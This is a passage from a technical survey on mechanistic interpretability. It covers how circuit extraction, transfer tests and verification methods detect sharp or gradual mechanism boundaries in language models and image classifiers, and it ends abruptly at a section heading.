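Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, asks why an attention head attends to a particular token. The head's score for a pair of tokens is

score = Σₖ (*x* · *u*ₖ) σₖ (*v*ₖ · *y*)

where *x* and *y* are the residual stream at the two positions. The vectors *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ and the numbers σₖ come from the head's weights and divide the comparison into separate channels. Each earlier component adds something to each channel.

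ACC++ calculates the effect of removing the most important of these contributions one by one, and stops when the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that made them. The whole process takes a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for name-task prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by the edges and channels they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the opening clause named the giver or the recipient first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording. Input classes that fit one model may therefore not fit another.

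Both clusters in GPT-2 small use the same attention head to copy the answer, but the head receives different information. If the recipient comes second, as in "Tom and Ana", earlier heads mark Ana as the second item in a pair. If the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of components would not show this difference. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as only suggestive.

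They also traced the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits clustered first by sentence template and then by language, and closely related languages had more similar circuits. These language clusters may reflect differences in vocabulary more than in procedure.

Franco and colleagues didn't test whether circuits transfer between clusters, but Rai and colleagues' tables include results for the two name orders in GPT-2 small. On prompts that name the giver first, the matching circuit scored 0.85 and the circuit from the other order scored 0.52. On prompts that name the recipient first, the scores were 0.59 and 0.55, a difference small enough to count as successful transfer. Transfer therefore succeeded in only one direction between two clearly separate clusters, which could happen with either one mechanism or two.

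### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits can differ even when the inputs are the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for the name task from GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. Each produced the right name on every prompt when all the edges outside it were set to zero.

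Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task. Their search selects edges that make a circuit succeed, so it shows that the model contains two circuits that can do the task, but it doesn't show how much the full model relies on each.

Makou and colleagues tested whether this variety could produce false boundaries between groups of inputs. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The rule was the same for all five sets of inputs, but the words differed. Four sets each used words from a different frequency band in Pythia's training data, and the fifth sampled from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They extracted three circuits per set from each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75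 circuits.

The circuits were found with ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if the output barely changes. If two edges can do the same job, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. When removing an edge changes the output by an amount close to the cutoff, small differences between inputs can also determine whether ACDC keeps that edge.

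The circuits differed by frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either one. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

These differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five sets, then added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81 to 97% as much as the band the edges came from.

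The core recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. A larger core, made of edges found in at least three of the five sets, recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. So edges that vary between circuits can matter even if they aren't specific to one kind of input.

Repeated extractions from the same band varied almost as much as extractions from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. But accuracy hardly changed when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the prompts used for another extraction. Anyone who extracted only one circuit per band would have found mostly different edges between bands and could easily have mistaken this for a change of mechanism.

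Makou and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on circuits. They patched the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

### Edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test depends on which edges the researcher preserves. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation preserves every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so information can also flow through edges outside the circuit.

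For the core shared by all five sets, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect under this evaluation. Transfer would also look better than it is, because the extra edges may supply what the circuit lacks.

Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the choice of unit also matters. They built circuits for six tasks in five models, using either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons as units. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of units and defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

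| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Component-level circuits are consistent within a task but not specific to it. Removing the circuit for addition hurts performance on school science questions about as much as removing the circuit for those questions. Neuron-level circuits are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Grouping inputs by shared components would therefore put very different tasks in nearly the same class, while grouping them by shared neurons would put almost every prompt in a class of its own.

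The scoring method also strongly affects overlap. Component-level circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when found by two different scoring methods, while circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56 when both were found by EAP-IG. A low overlap is therefore hard to interpret if the circuits came from different methods.

### Could the test have missed a boundary?

A successful transfer would mean little if the test couldn't detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt determined which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to use only the final word of the prompt to look up the answer in a table it had memorized in training.

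Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. So the researchers knew there were two mechanisms before they extracted any circuits.

The same procedure found a boundary here in all six models, though it had found none between frequency bands. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly, whereas the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

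That difference was large and built in on purpose. For the frequency bands, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could therefore miss a separate mechanism that the model uses for only 1% of the prompts in a band.

Makou and colleagues did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on a circuit's own band. They attribute it to the type of ablation, because it was no longer statistically significant when they replaced unselected edges with zeros or averages instead of values from corrupted prompts. The loss of significance is weaker evidence for the larger models, where using zeros reduced the circuits' accuracy to almost nothing and left little room for a difference to appear.

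### Whether the studies disagree

Two of these studies ran transfer tests between groups of inputs and reached different conclusions. The other two compared inputs in other ways.

| Study | Difference between inputs | Units of a circuit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, number of items, position, kind of name | Edges between components | Keep the circuit and try it on the other group |
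| Makou and colleagues | Frequency of the words | Edges between components | Keep the circuit and try it on the other group |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Edges divided into channels | Compare the circuits' structure |
| Li and Subramani | Task | Whole components or neurons | Remove the circuit and measure the damage |

Both transfer studies replace the values of unselected edges, so source-level inflation doesn't explain why their results differ. The difference more likely comes from the inputs. Makou and colleagues kept the rule fixed and changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed features such as the position of the answer, which could require the model to find it in a different way. The two studies' results agree on the most similar task, where all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence pairs transferred in both directions.

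The evidence for boundaries is weakest when circuits transfer in only one direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits extracted from rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the study with verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

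Circuit size can't explain the 86 one-way results in the same way, because Rai and colleagues kept 5% of the edges in every circuit. But 5% may capture the whole mechanism for an easy variant and only part of it for a harder one, so many of the 86 pairs may have no boundary.

The two-way failures also need to be checked with newly extracted circuits, which Rai and colleagues didn't do. They estimated chance variation by resampling the test prompts while keeping the same circuits. A second extraction could give different circuits, since those extracted from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the overlap was 0.30 to 0.48.

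Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. If circuits built this way still failed in both directions, a boundary would be much more likely. The change from names to letters is the best candidate, because its shortfalls exceeded chance in all three models. Until someone repeats the extractions, evaluators should at least test names and letters separately, since success on one may depend on parts of the model that the other doesn't use.

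## Boundaries that are gradual

A network can use several mechanisms on the same input, and their influence can shift gradually from one input to the next. When this happens, the mechanism doesn't change at a single point. Transfer tests then become much less informative, because they compare two groups of inputs on the assumption that any boundary runs between them. A tester can still report where the shift happens and how wide it is.

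### Three ways to look up an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about a list. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect pie with Ann. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the model carries to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer:

- The positional mechanism carries the pair's place in the list ("second") and takes the answer from that place.
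- The lexical mechanism carries the word in the question ("pie") and looks for the answer stored with it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer ("Ann") and follows it back to that word in the list.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a transformer reads from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the state at "pie" can include information about Ann, but the state at "Ann" can't include anything about pie, so the model can't find Ann by searching for a name marked with "pie".

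In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by pairing prompts like these:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

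They patched the last token's residual stream from the second prompt into the original. The model outputs jam if the patch carries "second place", ale if it carries "Ann", and pie if it carries a pointer to pie. If the patch has no effect, the output is still tea.

The model would also answer pie if the patch carried the finished answer. To rule this out, the team replaced pie in the second prompt with cod, which doesn't appear in the original. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model answer cod, but patching one layer later did, so the state at the earlier layer held a pointer and not yet the answer.

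### Position at the ends, a mixture in the middle

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included finding which box holds an object. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each linking two or three words.

When the patch carried a position at either end of the list, the model answered almost exclusively from that position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, so its share was U-shaped across the list. The other mechanisms accounted for the rest, and their shares depended on word order. The reflexive mechanism contributed more when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when the answer came last.

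Many of the remaining answers fitted none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the position encoded in the patch. For example, a patch carrying "tenth" might produce the ninth or eleventh item. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models on lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that the positional mechanism was always reliable at the ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Some earlier studies, which used only two or three groups, had concluded that position explained the behaviour. Adding filler sentences to make all the prompts equally long hardly changed the results, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position carried almost no information about the first half of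 the list, except for the first group.

Circuits also change gradually along a list. Rai and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring places in a list of eight boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth boxes, and transfer weakened in the same way. The two ends have the least similar circuits even though position should govern both, so the pattern is not U-shaped. This may be because the model uses the same mechanism at both ends but different edges to carry "first" and "eighth".

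### Mixing within a single prompt

Like an intermediate IIA, a share of 20% could mean that different prompts use different mechanisms or that every prompt uses a mixture. One experiment supports a mixture, because the model used position instead when the word that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed was missing from the original list. Its answers were then scattered around the patched position. The positional signal therefore seems to be present even when another mechanism would normally determine the answer.

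Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combination with a formula that scores each place *i* in the list:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ) + *w*ₗ × [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ × [*i* = *r*]

*p*, *l* and *r* are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, whose width σ depends on *p* and is largest towards the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*ₗ and *w*ᵣ also vary with place. This model applies all three mechanisms to every input, whereas Pîslar and colleagues' combined causal models assign each input to one algorithm.

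For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions reached 95% agreement with the model's next-token distribution. This figure measures the similarity between two probability distributions, not the share of answers predicted correctly, and even a uniform guess across the list scores 50%. Position alone scores 44%, and replacing the bell curve with a single exact place lowers the full formula's score to 85%. The comparison uses the model's distributions averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of *p*, *l* and *r*, so the formula may fit individual prompts less well.

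### Newer models mix differently

All nine models use the same method, RoPE, to represent word order in every attention layer. Many newer models vary the method between layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and found all three mechanisms in both designs. Position had the largest share in all 13 models that use RoPE uniformly, but in none of the nine that vary the method. Averaged over all places and tasks, position determined 46% of answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 17% in Gemma 4 2B. Some shares are hard to interpret because some swaps had no effect, including 40% of those in Gemma 4 12B.

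The mixture can affect which inputs a model gets wrong. Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that had the same training but different designs. In one task, the models had to find the value stored under one of four keys. Each key had four words, two of which were the same in every key. The RoPE model scored 85%, and the hybrid, which relied less on position, scored 57%. When the task was to return several values stored under one key, the hybrid scored 81% and the RoPE model 35%. The mechanism may not explain the whole difference, because a third model, with a shorter attention span in some layers but no shift away from position, also scored below the RoPE model on the similar keys, at 75%.

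The U-shape isn't universal either. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that models recalled early items best, with no recovery at the end of the list, possibly because 256 tokens of filler separated the list from the question. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports that models address facts by order of mention, but that the internal addresses of later facts crowd together. The prompt's format also matters. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), removing an item from one box also affected the model's predictions for other boxes, depending on their place in the list. This positional effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

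There is less evidence about the strongest commercial models. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have more sophisticated ways of linking words, but bases this on their success on a task, not on their internal states. A boundary measured in one model and prompt format therefore needs to be measured again in another.

### Arithmetic with many overlapping edges

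Looking up an item in a list uses three known mechanisms, but arithmetic may use hundreds of small rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even operands, particular digit patterns or two equal operands. Each contributes a little, and together they make 158 the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

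Each rule has its own edges, and the ranges can overlap. Suppose three neurons cover results of 150–180, 160–190 and 170–200. As the result rises from 155 to 195, the set of active neurons changes near 160, 170, 180 and 190. A rule for even numbers switches at every step. If a tester treated every switch as a boundary, almost every sum would form a separate class, as happens with activation regions.

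A single rule switching on or off usually matters little. When Nikankin and colleagues turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Counting active rules doesn't locate the errors either. Sums that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than sums it got right, but the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

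The same arithmetic may have no such edges when described at another level. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they patched the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 69% for hundreds. If this account is right, additions of three-digit numbers without carries share one mechanism. This account is compatible with the first, since a rule about a digit pattern can belong to a digit's group.

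Later work suggests that the format of an arithmetic question isn't a boundary, at least in Llama 3 models. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a shared set of neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Copying these neurons' values from a format where the model was right into one where it was wrong corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. But the copied values came from a run with the right answer, so they might have corrected the error even if the model computes them differently in each format.

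It isn't clear that the heuristics carry over to newer models. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and they warn that models that read each digit separately, as Gemma 4 12B does, may differ. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that directions that vary periodically with the number recovered 23% of the effect of patching the full numerical state in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

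### Reporting a location and a width

For a gradual boundary, a tester can measure how often patched answers follow a given mechanism at each input value *x*:

share(*x*) = swaps at *x* that follow the mechanism / all swaps at *x*

The location is the first value at which this share falls below a stated level, such as 50%. The width is the distance from the last value above a higher level, such as 75%, to the first value below a lower one, such as 25%. The following invented numbers illustrate the calculation for the positional mechanism in a list of 20 items.

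| Place in list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that follows position | 96% | 84% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 30% | 24% | 20% |

The boundary is at place 5 and is five places wide, from 2 to 7. If the share rises again near the end of the list, there is a second boundary, which needs its own location and width. The tester also has to state the length of the list and whether near misses count as following position, because both affect the shares.

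The boundary's location depends on the chosen level. At 80% the boundary would be at place 3, and at 15% there would be no boundary if the share never fell below 20%. The location also depends on the sample. With 100 swaps per place, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so the boundary could be at place 4. Distinguishing 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 swaps at that place.

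Ravulapalli and Chadha use a similar method to measure how many facts a model can recall. They fit a smooth curve and report its midpoint and slope, because a threshold alone can make a gradual decline look like a sudden jump. The slopes imply that recall declines much more gradually in some models than in others. The model with the steepest curve loses three quarters of its recall at 3.4 times the number of facts at which it loses one quarter. For the model with the flattest curve, the ratio is about 80, which is too large to observe in the tested range of 1 to 64 facts. These curves measure correct answers rather than mechanisms, but a tester could fit the same kind of curve to one side of a U-shaped pattern.

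### What happens to on and off points

A tester who uses on and off points assumes that a border completely separates two kinds of processing. In the invented example, the tester would put them at places 4 and 5, where the positional shares are 52% and 40%. If we assume for simplicity that each prompt uses only one mechanism, the chance that the test at place 4 uses position and the test at place 5 doesn't is 0.52 × 0.60, or about 31%. Moving the off point closer to the border would make the check stricter if the border were sharp, but here it only makes the two tests more alike.

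Placing the tests at the edges of the transition, places 2 and 7, raises the chance to 0.84 × 0.76, or about 64%. Even there, one test can't represent the whole class. At place 2, the network uses something other than position on only 16% of prompts, so a tester would need 18 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

If the model mixes the mechanisms within each prompt, as the fallback experiment suggests, repeating the test won't isolate any of them. The tester would instead need inputs on which a weak mechanism is likely to cause an error. For list lookup, these could be long lists of very similar items, with questions about positions at the ends, in the middle and throughout the transition.

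## Searching for a mechanism boundary, and proving there is none

A tester must know roughly where a boundary lies before measuring its exact location and width. If the boundary is unknown, the tester has to search for it, and can show that a range of inputs contains no boundary only with a proof that covers every input in the range. Existing search tools for neural networks look for behaviour boundaries, but a tester can reuse most of their structure by comparing internal values instead of outputs.

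### Searching a language model's outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compare the probabilities of all the answers rather than one answer per prompt. They adapted the method from physics, where researchers use it to find the conditions under which a material abruptly changes state.

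The method varies one number, *T*, in the prompt. For each point between two neighbouring values of *T*, it pools the model's answers for the *L* values to the left and for the *L* values to the right. The dissimilarity score that they mainly use works out as

*D* = ½ Σₓ (*P*_left(*x*) − *P*_right(*x*))² / (*P*_left(*x*) + *P*_right(*x*))

where *P*_left(*x*) and *P*_right(*x*) are the probabilities of answer *x* in the two pools. The score is 0 if the pools have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answer in common. It plays the role of a program derivative, with a fixed distance between inputs. Calculating it takes access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which not every commercial model provides.

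The first test prompt was "T is larger than 42. True or False?" A model that always answers correctly changes its answer between 42 and 43. With *L* = 3, its scores would be:

| Point between | 40 and 41 | 41 and 42 | 42 and 43 | 43 and 44 | 44 and 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Arnold and colleagues sampled 10,280 answers for each value of *T*. Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B both had a clear peak around 42. The Mistral, Llama 3 and Pythia base models, which weren't trained to follow instructions, had no peak. The peak is a behaviour boundary, but it doesn't show that the models compute "true" and "false" in different ways, because a single comparison of *T* with 42 would produce both answers.

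Arnold and colleagues then used the number alone as the prompt. All the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, which the researchers trace to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. The Mistral and Llama models, whose tokenizers don't depend on how common a number is, had no such peak. So the cause was a branch in ordinary code, which a tester could have found by reading the tokenizer's vocabulary. The same problem could affect any search over numbers, since two neighbouring values may reach the network as quite different inputs.

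Arnold and colleagues also varied a setting outside the prompt, the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. For Pythia-70M, the score peaked near 0.02 and near 0.5. Below the lower peak the model nearly always gave the same text, and above the higher one its text became disordered. Tests at temperature 0 may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when people use it at 0.7.

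### Moving from one image to another

Images, unlike numbers, have no natural order, so a search that halves an interval needs a path from one image to another. An image generator can provide one. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and moving gradually from one latent vector to another usually produces a series of plausible images.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use such paths in a tool called Mimicry. It generates an image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a handwritten 5, and looks up the classifier's second most likely label, perhaps 6. It then generates a 6 and mixes the two latent vectors:

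*w*′ = κ*w*₀ + (1 − κ)*w*_g

Here *w*₀ belongs to the 5 and *w*_g to the 6. The weights κ can differ between the generator's layers, some of which control shape and others texture or colour. An optimizer adjusts the weights to bring the classifier's probabilities for the two labels close together. On five datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, Mimicry found images closer to the boundary than two earlier tools did.

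A follow-up by Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, uses a halving search to find the smallest change in the mixture that flips the label. It also tests truncation, which pulls each latent vector towards the average one:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

A lower ψ gives more typical but less varied images. For each setting, the team collected 25 candidate boundary images, and people judged whether each still looked like a member of its class.

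| Dataset | ψ | Starting vectors tried | Valid images out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 (no truncation) | 504 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 455 | 20 |
| Clothing | 1 | 431 | 23 |
| Clothing | 0.6 | 392 | 24 |
| Small colour photographs | 1 | 275 | 13 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.6 | 158 | 17 |

Without truncation, about half of the photo boundary images and more than half of the digit boundary images were invalid. A boundary among unrecognizable images matters little to someone who will only use the classifier on real ones. Truncation helped, but it made the images less varied, so the search may have missed boundaries in unusual parts of the input space.

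Both tools use only the classifier's output. But the paths they construct would also suit a search for changes in the network's internal mechanism, because a single number gives each image's position on its path.

### The same search with an internal distance

A search for a mechanism boundary can combine these methods with circuit extraction. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model adds small and large numbers in the same way. The procedure would be:

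1. Choose a family of inputs in which one quantity varies. Here, the questions have the form "*m* + *n*", where *n* runs from 1 to 1,024 and *m* is random.
2. Compute an internal description at each value of *n* under examination. It could be a circuit extracted from many questions with that *n*, or the share of patched answers that follow a particular mechanism.
3. Compare the descriptions at neighbouring values. For circuits, the distance can be 1 minus their overlap.
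4. Repeat the extraction at the same value with new questions, and subtract the distance between the repeats from the distance between neighbours.
5. Narrow down the location wherever a difference remains.
6. Confirm it with a transfer test in both directions.

The tokenizer can spoil the first step, because a model that reads up to three digits as one token receives an extra token once *n* reaches 1,000. The tester should either stop at 999 or search the two ranges separately.

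Step 4 needs the subtraction because repeated extractions rarely give the same circuit. In Makou and colleagues' study of word frequency, where transfer tests found no boundary, the subtraction leaves only 0.019 of the average distance of 0.634 between bands in Pythia-1.4b. It leaves 0.10 to 0.28 for the seven pairs in Rai and colleagues' study that failed to transfer in either direction. These numbers show how much of a raw distance can be noise, but they don't give a threshold, because the two studies used different models and extraction methods.

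Step 6 is needed because two different circuits can do the same job. The test should use only edges that recur across several extractions, as Makou and colleagues recommend. As a control, the same test should succeed on two values from the same side of the boundary.

None of these studies ran all the steps. Arnold and colleagues searched along a varying quantity but compared only outputs. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for neighbouring positions in a list and tested whether the circuits transferred, but they extracted each circuit only once. Makou and colleagues repeated their extractions but compared only fixed groups.

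The procedure's error rates are therefore unknown. A good first trial would use a small network trained to have a known boundary, like the two-rule transformers that Makou and colleagues used to check their transfer test. Researchers could then count how often the search finds the boundary and how often it reports one that isn't there.

### When halving the interval works

If a model switches mechanism only once across 1,024 values, repeated halving finds the boundary in 10 steps. Suppose the model uses mechanism A up to *n* = 700 and mechanism B above it. The tester first confirms that the descriptions at 1 and 1,024 differ, then repeatedly examines the middle of the remaining range. If the description there matches the one at the lower end, the switch lies above that value. Otherwise, it lies below. The search examines 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701, and places the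 switch between 700 and 701. It takes 12 descriptions, including the two ends, while examining every value takes 1,024.

Suppose the model uses A up to 300, B from 301 to 700, and A again above 700. The descriptions at 1 and 1,024 match, so the search has no difference to narrow down and misses both boundaries. This case is realistic because the use of position in list lookup is strong at both ends and weak in the middle.

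A coarse grid reduces this risk. Examining every 32nd value and both ends takes 33 descriptions, and every stretch of at least 32 values contains an examined value. Locating each detected edge by repeated halving then takes five more descriptions, so finding both edges in this example takes 43. A stretch of eight values would still have about a 75% chance of falling between grid points.

The search can also go wrong in other ways:

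- If the mechanism changes from A to B, back to A and then to B again, the ends differ but halving finds only one of the three edges.
- If each comparison is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance, each comparison has to be right about 99.5% of the time.
- If the change is gradual, no neighbouring pair may stand out. Rai and colleagues' circuits for neighbouring boxes overlapped at least as much as circuits from two halves of the same data. A tester who compared only neighbours might therefore see nothing but noise, even though the circuits for the first and last boxes clearly differed.

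Wider windows help with gradual changes. The tester can pool several values on each side of a point, as Arnold and colleagues do for outputs, but this locates the change less precisely.

Because of these gaps, a search that finds no boundary is weak evidence that none exists. Even examining all 1,024 values would not show whether there is a boundary under other wordings of the question.

### What researchers can prove

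Three methods give guarantees that extend beyond the inputs a researcher has run, though none directly proves that a mechanism stays the same. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit matches the network on every input in a neighbourhood. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples in the dataset. *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2022) finds the range of changes to an image over which a classifier keeps relying on the same pixels.

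| Method | Guarantee covers | Networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | All images within a small distance of three examples | Image networks with 8 to 72 neurons or filters to choose from | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average |
| Anani and colleagues | All datasets within a stated number of edits | ResNet-50 and 101, ViT-B/16, GPT-2 small | About 2.4 times one ordinary extraction |
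| Munakata and colleagues | A range of brightness, position or covering patch for one image | Image classifiers with 100 to 14,824 neurons | Up to a limit of two hours per image, with many runs unfinished |

### A circuit for a whole neighbourhood

Hadad and colleagues start from a few images of the same class and allow every pixel to change by up to ε. They call a circuit robust if

|*C*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)| ≤ δ

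for every image *z* in that neighbourhood. *G*(*z*) is the full network's score for the correct class, and *C*(*z*) is the circuit's score when every component outside it outputs zero.

There are infinitely many of these images, so a verification program calculates the range of values that each neuron can take instead of running the network on every image. For example, if an input *x* lies between 0.5 and 1.5, then ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5. The program passes these ranges from layer to layer and splits them into cases if they are too wide. To compare a circuit with its network, the team joins them into one larger network with a shared input and uses the program to bound the difference between their scores.

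The extraction starts with every component and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a component out only if the program can still prove the bound. The resulting circuits were slightly larger than those from an ordinary extraction that checked only the example images, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 in the network for small colour photographs. But only 9.5 to 46.5% of the ordinary circuits, depending on the dataset, were robust over the neighbourhood, so agreement on the example images was a poor guide to agreement on nearly identical ones.

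If a circuit is robust, anything it leaves out can change the network's score for the correct class by at most δ. This is some evidence against a boundary, but the evidence is weaker for larger circuits, because the full network is trivially a robust circuit for any set of inputs, with no error. As the neighbourhood grows, the circuit that can be proved robust approaches the full network. In the digit classifier, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network.

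Even a small circuit can be proved robust across a neighbourhood that contains a mechanism boundary, because a circuit that includes the mechanisms from both sides will pass. The proof also allows the circuit's result to differ from the network's. In the main experiments on digits and photographs, the allowed difference δ was 2 points in the correct class's score, and the proof did not limit the other classes' scores, so the circuit and the network could still choose different labels.

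A difference between two robust circuits also does not prove that there is a boundary. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that can each be 0 or 1. The network always outputs *x*₂. One component holds *x*₂, another holds *x*₁, and a third holds *x*₁ exclusive-or *x*₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The first component is a complete circuit by itself. The other two also form a complete circuit, because combining them by exclusive-or cancels *x*₁ and leaves *x*₂. The two circuits share no component, but both match the network's output on all four input combinations. An extraction could return one circuit for one neighbourhood and the other for the next, although the network does the same thing throughout.

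A tester would therefore do better to test one small circuit on both neighbourhoods together. The definition covers any union of neighbourhoods, so it allows this. If the proof succeeds, the circuit is enough in both neighbourhoods, but the space between them remains unchecked unless they overlap.

### A circuit that doesn't depend on a few examples

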